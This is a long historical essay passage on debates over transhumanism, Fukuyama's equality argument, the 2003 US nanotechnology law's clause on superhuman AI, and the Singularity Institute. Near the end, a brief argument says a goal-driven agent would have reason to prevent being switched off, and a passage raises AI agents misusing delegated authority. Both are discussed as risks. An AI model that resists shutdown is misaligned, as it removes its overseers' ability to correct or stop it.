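Fukuyama believed that people deserve equal rights because they share a human nature, so he saw transhumanism, which aimed to change that nature, as a threat to equality. Kass, who chaired the bioethics council on which Fukuyama sat, worried more about what enhancement would do to the person who chose it. A review in The Christian Century compared the two men and listed Fukuyama's persistent attention to the technology's political consequences among his strengths. Several writers on the left also opposed remaking human beings, though for different reasons. Most of them focused on genes and drugs, but the environmentalist Bill McKibben also wrote about robots.

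### From the end of history to Factor X

Fukuyama became famous for arguing, in a 1989 essay and a 1992 book, that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. He thought it had outlasted its rivals because it suits human beings. Markets meet their material wants, and equal rights meet their desire for others to recognise their worth.

Fukuyama himself saw that if democracy lasts because human nature stays the same, a technology that changes human nature could end it. In a 1999 essay, quoted in the podcast host Joseph Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, he wrote that history cannot end until science does. He gave an example in a 2025 interview with Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*. Governments that wanted obedient citizens had tried labour camps and propaganda, he said, and failed because these could not overcome human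 nature, but a government that could breed or drug people into obedience might succeed.

*Our Posthuman Future* (2002) argues that rights depend on human nature. Fukuyama thought neither religion nor law and custom could support a right that holds everywhere, because people will never agree about what God commands, and laws and customs differ between countries. The usual objection to basing rights on human nature is that facts about what people are like don't show how we should treat them. Fukuyama answered that needs, desires and happiness connect the two, though philosophers still have to work out which of them matter most. But if philosophers must sort the good parts of our nature from the bad, they need a standard other than human nature.

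Fukuyama argued that if you ignore everything that varies between people, such as race, talent and wealth, something remains that entitles each of them to the same basic respect. He called it *Factor X*. He said it was reason, language, emotion, consciousness and other qualities all "coming together in a human whole", rather than any one of them. He wrote that every member of the species has the genes to develop into such a whole.

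Defining Factor X as a bundle of qualities avoids the problems of relying on just one. A newborn would fail a test of reason, and a mouse would pass a test of the ability to suffer. But Fukuyama didn't say how much of the bundle anyone could change before Factor X disappeared. A woman whose genes gave her an excellent memory would still speak, love and feel guilty. His definition also has trouble with a child whose genetic disorder prevents normal brain development. That child lacks the genes for a complete human life, yet Fukuyama would hardly have denied it rights.

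Fukuyama's book called for government institutions to evaluate biotechnology, as CBHD (2003), a Christian bioethics centre, noted in its review. American regulators judged whether treatments were safe and effective, and had little say over private fertility clinics. Fukuyama wanted a new agency that could also weigh moral questions and regulate private research. He would have banned the cloning of people and let the agency permit therapy while restricting enhancement.

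Critics said that nobody could draw a clear line between therapy and enhancement. Fukuyama answered that regulators draw unclear lines all the time. He was right, but regulators also move those lines. In 2003, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for healthy children who were very short, roughly the shortest 1.2 per cent.

### What the book says about machines

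*Our Posthuman Future* discusses artificial intelligence briefly, in a passage on consciousness that Walker quotes at length. Fukuyama complained that AI researchers avoided the question of consciousness by changing the subject. He described the Turing test as assuming that a machine that behaves exactly like a person must also be the same inside. He found this assumption a mystery, because the machine would "obviously" have no awareness of what it was doing.

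He then named Moravec and Kurzweil as authors who expected sufficiently complex machines to have human attributes such as consciousness. He agreed that this would matter a great deal, since it would prove that people are only complicated machines that could be made of silicon as well as neurons, but he thought it very unlikely. He suspected that machines would come "very close" to human intelligence, but he could not see how they would acquire emotions such as fear, hope or sexual desire, because nobody understood what emotions are or why people have them. He considered emotions at least as important to human dignity as reason, because they are the source of everything people want and value.

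Fukuyama was unfair to Turing, who offered his test in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, and who admitted finding something mysterious about consciousness. More seriously, Fukuyama expected machines nearly as intelligent as people but asked only whether they would have feelings, not what they might do. Computers already beat people at chess without feeling anything, and Vinge's singularity would not require feelings either.

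### Two pages in *Foreign Policy*

In its September/October 2004 issue, the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers which idea would most threaten humanity if people embraced it. Fukuyama (2004) warned against transhumanism in a two-page article, *Transhumanism*. Other articles in the series warned against spreading democracy, free money and hating America. The phrase "the world's most dangerous idea", often attributed to Fukuyama, comes from the magazine's heading for all eight choices, "The World's Most Dangerous Ideas".

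Fukuyama thought it would be a mistake to dismiss transhumanists as a cult that took science fiction too seriously, though he admitted it was tempting. His reason was that ordinary medicine was already moving in their direction, with mood drugs, muscle treatments and gene therapies that could be used to enhance people as well as treat them.

Fukuyama wrote that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism. The Declaration of Independence said that all men are created equal, but women and black people did not count in 1776. It took long political struggles to establish that being human is enough for equal rights. If some people made themselves superior, he asked, what rights would they claim, and what rights would be left for everyone else? Joy had raised the same fear in 2000, when he warned against dividing humanity into unequal species. Fukuyama thought the threat was even greater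 for people in poor countries, who probably could not afford the technology.

His second argument was that people's good traits depend on their bad ones. He wrote that without aggression people could not defend themselves, and without jealousy they would never feel love. Even death, in his view, helps the species adapt. Changing one important trait would therefore change others linked to it, with results that nobody can foresee.

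Fukuyama expected people to adopt transhumanism gradually, accepting one attractive offer after another, each sensible on its own, without noticing the moral harm. He saw the beginnings of this in parents who gave their children drugs to alter their behaviour.

Fukuyama's examples all come from biology and medicine. The article doesn't mention machine intelligence or the singularity, so it is a mistake to cite it as an attack on the singularity. The closest he came to either subject was quoting a press release about "Cyborg Thinkers" as an example of the movement's silliness.

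The argument about linked traits is partly right. A gene that protects against malaria causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit two copies. But some changes seem to do very little harm. In 2006 researchers in Texas reported that black Americans born with one inactive copy of a gene called PCSK9 had 88 per cent less heart disease and no obvious harm. Drug companies have since copied the effect, and they had good reason to expect it to be safe because these people had lived with it from birth. Fukuyama's warning is much stronger for traits such as jealousy, which involve many genes and which no known healthy population lacks.

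Gradual adoption can also make a technology safer, because people can stop when something goes wrong. This works well for pills but less well for changes to embryos, since the harm may appear only after the children have grown up and had children themselves.

### Do equal rights need a shared essence?

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, answered Fukuyama the same year. He took Fukuyama's joke that transhumanists were the last people he would like to see live for ever as a wish for their death, which was unfair. His analysis of the equality argument was better. He found three assumptions in it:

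1. There is a human essence.
2. Only beings who have it possess value in themselves and deserve equal rights.
3. Enhancement would destroy it.

Bostrom doubted the first assumption, because human genes are always changing, but focused on the others. He imagined a visitor from space who is conscious and can tell right from wrong. Nobody would think it acceptable to kill her just because she lacked a human essence, so the second assumption is false if "essence" means something only humans have. Fukuyama could define it more broadly, as the capacity to act morally, but then the third assumption fails, because a person who lives longer and remembers more can still act morally, for example by keeping a promise.

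This is a good reply, and the philosopher John Rawls had explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how such a standard can support equality. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. Similarly, people may differ in their capacity for morality, but everyone who has enough of it gets the same rights. Enhancement would increase some people's capacity without giving them extra rights.

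Fukuyama later came close to accepting this. When Walker asked in the 2025 interview whether Neanderthals would have had rights, Fukuyama said that people would want to protect them because they felt pain and loved their children, but that they might not have been capable of voting. He compared them to children, who have some rights but no vote. He was now matching particular rights to particular abilities, which does not require a single human essence.

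People can still single out a smaller group for extra rights. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes, and many British university graduates did have a second vote until Parliament abolished it in 1948. Enhanced people might demand something similar. But Britain ended the graduates' privilege even though not everyone had a degree, so large differences in ability don't have to lead to unequal rights.

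In *Transhumanism*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in August 2004, the science writer Ronald Bailey replied that slavery and tyranny were common when nobody had any enhancements. He argued that equality came from liberal laws that apply to clever and stupid people alike, and he saw no reason why these laws should not also cover posthumans. Bailey's history shows that a shared nature is not enough to produce equality, but it leaves open whether equality could survive without one, because every society so far has consisted of ordinary humans.

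Fukuyama thought history supported his argument. He told Walker that poor people in the Middle Ages were shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats because they ate badly, and that the visible difference strengthened the belief in separate political classes. The evidence on height is better for later centuries. In early nineteenth-century England, poor boys of 14 who joined a naval charity were nearly 15 centimetres shorter than boys of the same age at the Sandhurst military college. Physical differences may help to justify privilege, but such gaps still existed in 1867 and 1884, and they didn't stop Parliament from giving many working men the vote.

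These examples concern what people deserve, or what they have obtained from others not very different from themselves. Thomas Hobbes gave a harsher account of equality in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that people were equal for practical purposes because even the weakest could kill the strongest, alone or with help. If enhancement ended that balance, the unenhanced might still have a valid claim to equal rights but no way to enforce it. This argument supports Fukuyama's fear better than Factor X does. Because it depends on power, it would apply equally to superhuman machines.

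### If only the rich can pay

The political danger depends partly on how quickly a gap between families could grow. In 2019 a team led by the geneticist Shai Carmi estimated that parents who chose the most promising of several embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. Suppose that a group of rich families did this in every generation and married only one another. After *n* generations, their advantage would be

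2.5 × *n* points,

or 25 points after ten generations, which would take about 250 years. If they always married people from families that never used the technique, each child would inherit only half of the accumulated advantage before getting a new one. The total would be

2.5 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) points,

which never reaches 5. A genetic upper class would therefore need social barriers as well as money. Better techniques would shorten the wait, of course. If each generation gained 15 points, two generations of marrying within the group would be enough to open a gap of 30.

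Bailey expected enhancement to reduce inequality rather than create a caste system. Memory pills could be cheap, he wrote, and safe genetic engineering would let parents give a child advantages that luckier children already have. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Redesigning Humans* (2002) that it would be easier to raise a poor performer to the average than to improve a genius. He also thought a ban would leave enhancement to the rich, who could travel to a country that allowed it.

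Both points are reasonable, but prices don't fall by themselves in time to help everyone. Effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996 and cost over $10,000 a year. An Indian manufacturer offered a version for about $350 in 2001, and in the meantime millions of Africans died without treatment. A similar delay would do lasting damage if the treatment had to begin before birth. Bostrom agreed that enhancements should be as cheap and widely available as possible. Fukuyama thought that voters might demand genetic help for people at the bottom, which could lead a democracy back to eugenics.

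Stock thought genetic enhancement was inevitable because it would come out of ordinary medical research. Fukuyama agreed that it would start this way but believed governments could still control it. So far regulators have done better than Stock implied with his subtitle, *Our Inevitable Genetic Future*. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sent the scientist to prison for three years. When Fukuyama spoke to Walker in 2025, these three were still the only publicly known children born from edited embryos. Fukuyama expected more, because the project would tempt anyone "with a lot of money and ambition".

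### Critics on the left

Fukuyama had been close to the neoconservatives, but many opponents of enhancement had very different politics. McKibben, for example, had written one of the first popular books about global warming. In *Enough* (2003), he argued that people in rich countries already had enough power over nature and should leave their children's genes alone. He accepted gene therapy for sick patients, which would not affect their descendants.

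McKibben, who had trained hard for a marathon, began by arguing that a runner with engineered muscles could never know whether a good race was his own achievement. This is close to Kass's argument about effort, but McKibben added one about competition. Parents would improve their children to keep up with the neighbours' children, and each child would go out of date as quickly as software, because younger siblings would get better genes. If everybody gained the same advantage in the competition for university places, nobody would be better placed than before. A gene that prevented cancer would be different, because its benefit doesn't depend on other people lacking it.

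McKibben also discussed robotics and nanotechnology. He took the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec seriously and largely sided with Joy. To show that societies can turn down a powerful technology, he pointed to the Amish, to China's abandonment of its great ocean fleets in the fifteenth century, and to Japan, where the rulers of the seventeenth century restricted guns. The Japanese example is weaker than it looks, because the policy lasted while Japan had peace at home and few dealings with foreign powers, and collapsed after American warships arrived in 1853. This supports Vinge's view that bans fail under competition, at least when competitors can reach the country that imposes the ban.

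In 2002 George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, proposed a treaty with Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They predicted that posthumans would regard normal people as savages fit for slavery or slaughter, and that normal people might strike first. They called species-altering experiments "potential weapons of mass destruction" in a passage that Bailey quotes.

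Bailey called the scenario over the top. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of their DNA, while He Jiankui was trying to change one gene. A few edits of that sort would not produce a new species. Bailey also argued that liberal institutions increasingly restrain stronger groups from destroying weaker ones. But he passed over the authors' point that people who expect an attack may strike first even if their enemy never planned one. The fear of posthumans could therefore cause violence long before any existed.

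Governments had an early chance to adopt part of the plan. In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against cloning people. Almost every country opposed cloning babies, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34. A treaty covering all inherited changes would have been much harder to get, because cloning people was the subject on which governments agreed most.

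Jürgen Habermas, the leading philosopher of the German left, gave perhaps the most original argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (published in German in 2001). He imagined a young woman who learns that her parents chose her genes to suit their plans. If they had merely pushed her towards music, she could argue with them, reject their reasons and give up the piano, but she can't reject her genes in this way. Habermas thought that she might no longer feel herself to be the sole author of her life, and that she could never be her parents' equal in this respect, because they had designed her and she could not do the same to them. He accepted genetic treatment for serious diseases, since a child could be expected to agree to it later.

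Unlike Fukuyama's, this argument would still apply if every family had the same enhancements for free. But it is weaker when the gene is useful for almost anything. Parents who choose perfect pitch have a particular life in mind, but a daughter given a good memory is still free to become a lawyer or a poet. Another possible answer came from Stock, who thought engineers might put added genes on an extra chromosome and let the child decide as an adult whether to switch them on. That might work for a gene that slows ageing, but not for one that shapes a child's brain.

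### Fukuyama on AI, 2023 to 2026

*My Q&A with Francis Fukuyama on AI and liberal democracy* recalls that Fukuyama described the information technology revolution as "benign" while he was warning about biotechnology. But in June 2023 he told The Signal (2023), an American magazine, that he expected AI-made fake videos to become so common within a couple of years that people would trust nothing digital and interpret what they saw along party lines. He was worried about what people could do with AI rather than what machines might do on their own.

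In the 2025 interview, he told Walker that the internet had been much more disruptive than he expected, but that biotechnology was still the "more fundamental" challenge because it could change what a human being is. He still considered the Turing test ridiculous. He said chatbots were already hard to distinguish from people in many respects, but could imitate anger without feeling it. He no longer said that machines would obviously lack awareness. He called that an open question and said he had no idea how to settle it.

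He had also become less sure that Factor X belongs only to humans. His dog dreamed and showed emotions much like a small child's, and he thought people might find that many animals share parts of it. Walker suggested that AI systems might gain political rights just by persuading enough people that they were conscious. Fukuyama answered, "Well, yeah, maybe." He thought power would be the bigger issue, and suspected that people would eventually let machines make life-and-death decisions.

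In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published in October 2025, Fukuyama disputed the claim that superintelligent machines would make rich economies grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, an economy doubles in about seven years. He argued that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds growth back. His best example was clean water in poor cities. Engineers already know how to build a good water system, but residents don't want to pay for it, unions fear for their members' jobs, and armed gangs profit from selling water at high prices. He also argued that no machine can avoid the slow work of building things, watching them fail and trying again.

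More and Hanson had made similar objections in 1998. The water example is strong because an excellent plan doesn't disarm a gang. Fukuyama went too far when he concluded that a machine would have "no way of overcoming" such problems, since people sometimes overcome them through bargaining and persuasion, which are also skills. His own essay praises AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes and saves biologists a lot of slow laboratory work. In any case, slow economic growth would not protect anyone from a dangerous machine.

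Less than a year later, Fukuyama announced that he had changed his mind about the risk. The philosopher Jaime Nubiola, in *Pensar la IA*, quotes the essay that Fukuyama published on 21 September 2026. Fukuyama was worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, because people were giving them more and more authority. He still did not think superintelligence was the main danger. Some agents managed email, but others selected military targets or drew up business strategies. Fukuyama had studied delegation in armies and government offices for decades, and knew that no large organisation can work without it.

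This differs from the argument he made in 2002 and 2004. An agent can misuse its authority whether or not it has feelings, and without anyone altering a human gene. The argument is closer to the passage by Kaczynski that had alarmed Joy, where people hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back. Fukuyama's views on biotechnology have changed much less. In *Cosplaying as the Last Man*, the writer Richard Hanania (2026) introduced a November interview with him and listed life extension and genetic engineering among their disagreements.

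Nubiola found the essay reassuring and thought people could always unplug the machines, as the astronaut in the film *2001* disconnects the computer HAL. But the astronaut could fly the ship without HAL, whereas a bank or an army might no longer be able to manage without its agents.

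## How did these debates shape what the press, governments and scholars made of the singularity?

The debates of 1993 to 2005 clearly influenced one American law and the careers of a few people who later built AI. There is much less evidence that the debates reached the general public. Reporters wrote mainly about the people who believed in a singularity, or about nanotechnology getting out of control, and officials who took an interest were usually dealing with nanotechnology too.

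### Cults, science fiction and grey goo

Journalists began covering the Extropians before they covered the idea of the singularity. Hughes thought Ed Regis's October 1994 profile in *Wired* had made the group widely visible, but *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a version of his essay published by IEET, a think tank he co-founded, gives no figures. Despite the publicity, the Extropy Institute was still tiny five months later.

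McClellan's cover story in *The Observer* introduced the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". Six days later, *The Ottawa Citizen* published a version of the same story, *Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995), with an introduction promising freedom, space travel and "an end to cellulite". The articles in both countries came from one reporter's visit, so a count of articles would overstate how many journalists had looked into the subject.

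Writers drew comparisons with religion early on. In 1999 *Wired* called the Extropians "techno-believers with boundless faith" in science. Robert Owen quoted the description on their email list and saw nothing wrong with it. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* includes the question of why some journalists call technology "the new religion", presumably because members were often asked it. The best-known joke comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where the singularity is called "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Protestants that Christ will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven. The phrase later became "the rapture of the nerds".

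Joy gave newspapers a different story, in which a respected insider warned of disaster. Newspaper readers could have followed the whole story without coming across the idea of machines cleverer than people. Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller about the danger, came out in November 2002, and the following April *The Mail on Sunday* reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The prince later wrote that he had never used the term. In a 2004 report on nanotechnology for the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering said they had seen no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future.

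Reviewers of *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 did have to discuss that idea. Janet Maslin of *The New York Times* found the book "startling in scope and bravado". The physicist Paul Davies, writing in *Nature* the next year, enjoyed it as speculation but advised readers to be very skeptical, since exponential growth doesn't last. *Time* put the singularity on its cover in February 2011 with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Both the date and the promise of immortality came from Kurzweil, whereas Vinge had defined the singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence and thought it might kill everyone.

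In these prominent articles, journalists treated the subject as a cult, as science fiction or as a coming catastrophe. The articles aren't a random sample, so they don't establish which treatment was most common.

### Two official reports on improving people

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a workshop that led to a report of more than 400 pages, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science were merging because all four would soon be working at the same tiny scale. They wanted the government to speed this up. They foresaw benefits such as fast connections between brains and machines, and thought the century could end in world peace and universal prosperity.

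This is close to Vinge's intelligence amplification, but the editors may not have got it from him, since engineers had been working on medical brain implants for decades. The evidence of a personal connection with transhumanism is firmer, because Bainbridge, a sociologist who had made his name studying new religions, openly sympathised with the movement.

The European Commission asked its own group of experts to consider the same technologies. Their 2004 report, *Converging Technologies – Shaping the Future of European Societies*, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann drafted, preferred engineering *for* the mind to engineering *of* the mind. A cockpit display that a tired pilot can read at a glance would be engineering for the mind, and a chip in the pilot's brain would be engineering of the mind. The group wanted governments to choose social goals first and then look for technologies to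 serve them.

Nordmann later explained what he disliked about the American approach in a 2007 article, "If and Then", which described a common pattern in writing about the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer says that *if* brain implants ever make people far cleverer, society will face a crisis of inequality. A page later, the writer drops the "if" and treats the crisis as needing attention now. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which is scarce, on things that might never happen. His description fits some of Joy's critics as well as his admirers. But a low probability is not always a reason for governments to wait, because some precautions take decades to prepare.

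### How superhuman AI got into an American law

The House Committee on Science held a hearing on nanotechnology and society on 9 April 2003, while Congress was considering a bill to fund the field. The briefing paper in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) discusses Joy's essay and Crichton's *Prey* before any evidence about toxic particles. This is good evidence that Joy's warnings had reached Congress, though the staff added that many experts considered them science fiction. The staff summarized his fear as "intelligent, self-replicating, nanoscale robots". Joy had mostly treated intelligent robots and self-copying nanomachines as separate dangers, so the summary is closer to the plot of *Prey* than to his essay.

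Two of the four witnesses, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, already expected technology to transform human life within decades. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil predicted that in a couple of decades computers would have more capacity than the human brain and engineers would be finishing their copy of its design. The other witnesses were Vicki Colvin, a chemist who studied the safety of nanomaterials, and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Winner (2003) wrote afterwards that only he had asked whether nanotechnology deserved the money more than other national needs did.

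The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, asked each of them for the most serious legitimate concern. Kurzweil named self-replication, and repeated his comparison with antivirus software to argue for spending far more on defences. Winner objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, whereas new materials could enter the body and the environment and might be impossible to recall. Colvin replied that the government's list of goals for nanotechnology included no self-replicating machines. She was more worried about the tiny particles already in cosmetics, which researchers knew very little about.

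According to InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns*, Boehlert expected the truth to lie between the technophiles' and the technophobes' forecasts. This was a tactful position, but the truth may not lie between them.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, then turned to the question of when machines would surpass human intelligence. He said he believed Kurzweil had written that it would take about 30 years, and he asked all four witnesses for their own estimates. He advised them to pick a distant date, because the committee would forget their answers in less than a decade. Kurzweil said 26 years, which matched his existing forecast of 2029. Colvin said 45 years and Peterson said 25 to 30. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never," and predicted that the public would be distressed to learn it was paying for research towards a successor to the human species.

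Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, remembered this exchange as a "consensus of experts" that a computer would pass the Turing test and exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Only Kurzweil and Peterson had given a figure near 25, and neither mentioned the Turing test in answering him. Sherman also repeated Peterson's remark that a picture of the world in 30 years might be wrong if it sounds like science fiction but is certainly wrong if it doesn't. The remark is a good answer to people who dismiss every strange forecast, but it doesn't help in choosing between such forecasts.

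Three weeks after the hearing, Sherman put his concern into the bill through an amendment, which the House Committee on Science accepted by voice vote on 1 May, according to its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) treated the amendment as one of several extras with which politicians had "festooned" the bill. The wording changed twice more.

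| Date in 2003 | Document | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Sherman's amendment, as the committee printed it | "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" |
| 6 May | The committee's explanation of the bill | "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today" |
| 3 December | The final act | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |

Sherman told the House on 7 May that new kinds of intelligence might protect people, compete with them or regard them as pets (Congressional Record, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003). AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that members debated for almost three hours, mainly about the effects on society. They passed the bill 405 to 19. On 20 November Boehlert told the House that the final text came out of two months of negotiations with the Senate, but he did not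 say who had rewritten Sherman's phrase (Congressional Record, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, 2003).

U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) requires the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that researchers and officials consider ethical and social concerns, including "the potential use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence" and its use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The term "artificial intelligence" was narrower than Sherman's earlier "nonhuman intelligence", which could also have covered genetically engineered animals. Sherman had these in mind too, and in his 2007 speech he imagined a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain that could beat people's grandchildren on the law school entrance exam.

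The clause can therefore be traced through public records from Kurzweil's forecast to Sherman's question and then to his amendment. Joy's essay played a less direct part. It helped give the committee a reason to hold the hearing, but Sherman did not cite it when he asked his question. The act doesn't use the word "singularity".

The other witnesses also influenced the law. Winner had proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear evidence and advise on policy. The committee voted the idea down on 1 May, but Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, revived it on the House floor, and the act lists citizens' panels among the ways to consult the public. Winner wrote on 9 May, in an update printed by the technology and society newsletter NetFuture, that everybody was surprised at what had become of his proposal. In 2008 federally funded researchers brought together 74 Americans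 in six places to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement, an exercise close to what he had proposed.

Peterson wanted physicists to judge whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was feasible. The House bill ordered such a study, which would have been the most direct test of Drexler's machines. In the final act, Congress kept a clause about superhuman AI but replaced the study with one on "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists already knew this was possible in simple cases.

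### What the clause changed

Sherman had also wanted at least 5 per cent of the programme's money to go to research on ethics and social effects. On the House bill's $2.36 billion over three years, this would have come to

0.05 × $2.36 billion = $118 million.

The act required officials to consider superhuman AI but reserved no money for this, because the committee had rejected the proposal. Congress also ordered a one-time study of whether the country needed standards or guidelines for several possible uses of nanotechnology, including AI. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* shows that the Council followed the act's instructions in its 2006 review, but the review is best known for its cautious verdict on molecular manufacturing.

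The clause was still in the U.S. Code (2018). In 2023 the president's science advisers, PCAST (2023), recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the act, arguing that nanotechnology was now well established. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025), one of the reviews the act still requires, concentrated on laboratories, equipment and skilled people.

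By then AI companies were training powerful systems in data centres, and a law about a nanotechnology research programme imposed no duties on them. Congress had noticed the possibility of superhuman AI two decades early but addressed it in a law about the wrong industry. The mistake was understandable in 2003, when Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to provide both brain scans and the next generation of computers.

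Sherman returned to the problem in his 2007 speech, where he pointed out that a washing machine doesn't care if someone turns it off, while his pet mouse does seem to care. He called this quality "ambition" and had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop useful computers without it. The distinction between intelligence and ambition is sensible, and few legislators were making it. But a machine may not need a survival instinct to resist being turned off. An agent ordered to deliver a parcel can't do so if it is switched off, which gives a clever enough agent a reason to prevent that.

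### The Singularity Institute and the study of extinction

In July 2000, a few months after Joy's essay appeared, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to bring about a singularity, which Joy wanted to prevent. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the institute's first long work, considered relinquishment and rejected it. By then he was worried about how to give a machine good aims and make sure it kept them. This was the institute's central problem, and it had little to learn from Joy, who had written little about it.

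Bostrom took more from Joy. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" listed engineered germs and the misuse of nanotechnology among the ways humanity might end, alongside a badly programmed superintelligence. He proposed *differential technological development*, in which governments slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A government might, for example, fund faster vaccine development before research that made viruses easier to alter. This kept part of Joy's aim without asking everybody to stop developing the dangerous technologies, but it works only if officials can tell in advance which research is protective.

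The bioethicists had much less influence on this work. Bostrom answered Kass and Fukuyama at length, but he did so in separate papers on enhancement and dignity. His definition of an existential risk included a category called the "crunch", which covered any outcome in which human life goes on but people permanently lose the chance to become posthuman. If the future Kass and Fukuyama preferred lasted for ever, it would count as a disaster under this definition, even if everyone in it was happy. Bostrom was open about valuing a posthuman future, but a reader who shared Kass's view of the good life would have no reason to accept the category.

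The institute probably had its greatest effect on a few people with money or technical skill. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the discussion had mostly taken place outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and workshops the institute organised. Its annual Singularity Summit began at Stanford in 2006. At the 2010 summit Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. Legg has said that reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001 helped convince him that human-level AI would arrive around 2028. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

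These are the best-documented cases of influence, because the people involved described their own reasons. The outcome was the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted, since by then he was warning companies not to build such machines. These cases don't show that his influence made AI arrive much sooner. The neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 came from a university group in Toronto, and any company could have followed the group's lead once graphics cards were fast enough.

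### Is the singularity a religious idea?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest case for the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that Moravec and Kurzweil had taken over the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect God to replace it soon with a perfect one and give them glorious new bodies. In the robotics version, biology is the corrupt world, evolution takes the place of God, and the new body is a computer or a robot. Geraci also thought such promises helped researchers win prestige and money.

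The pattern fits Kurzweil well, since he has kept boxes of his dead father's papers in the hope that an AI can one day recreate his father. It fits Vinge's 1993 paper less well, because Vinge did not promise salvation and thought that survivors might end up as components in a larger mind. It hardly fits Good. Geraci's claim about money needs separate evidence, because a roboticist can win a grant for practical work, such as a better gripper, from an official who has never heard of uploading.

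Even if the forecast of a singularity fit the pattern of an apocalyptic story perfectly, that would not show it was false. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors build a peaceful world state. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. Someone who had dismissed the whole story as a secular apocalypse would have been wrong about atomic bombs, which were later built, although the peaceful world state never arrived.

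The comparison does give a reason to discount what believers say. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of superhuman machines by a certain date, and then meets an enthusiast who is certain of it. If the enthusiast would be just as certain whether or not the evidence supported him, his certainty is equally likely in both cases. The odds stay where they were:

(0.20 / 0.80) × 1 = 0.25,

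which is still a 20 per cent chance. His testimony is worthless, but a graph he shows may still be accurate. Critics who call the singularity a religion often stop after dismissing the testimony, when they also need to check the graph.

The singularity also differs from most prophecies because Kurzweil published dates and measurable claims, which outsiders could assess without sharing his hopes.

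### What later scholars made of it

The historian W. Patrick McCray asked how such ideas gained influence and mostly set aside the question of salvation. *The Visioneers* (2012) follows Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies in the 1970s. McCray's term "visioneer" combines "visionary" and "engineer" and describes people who did detailed technical work on a distant future and also recruited supporters, reporters and politicians. In June 1992, Drexler explained nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. The government later built a large nanotechnology programme that largely left out Drexler's machines. McCray's method suits the history of the 2003 act because a handful of people exerted influence in person, and those who drew attention to the subject did not control what followed.

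Apolline Taillandier, who studies the history of political thought, treats transhumanism as a set of political arguments. In articles published in 2021, she showed that its supporters told several stories about the posthuman future. The Extropians imagined free individuals and markets expanding without limit. Later writers such as Bostrom put the survival of humanity first, which requires experts and institutions to manage the danger. Her account explains how two people could expect the same superhuman machine and draw opposite conclusions about government, which the religious comparison leaves out.

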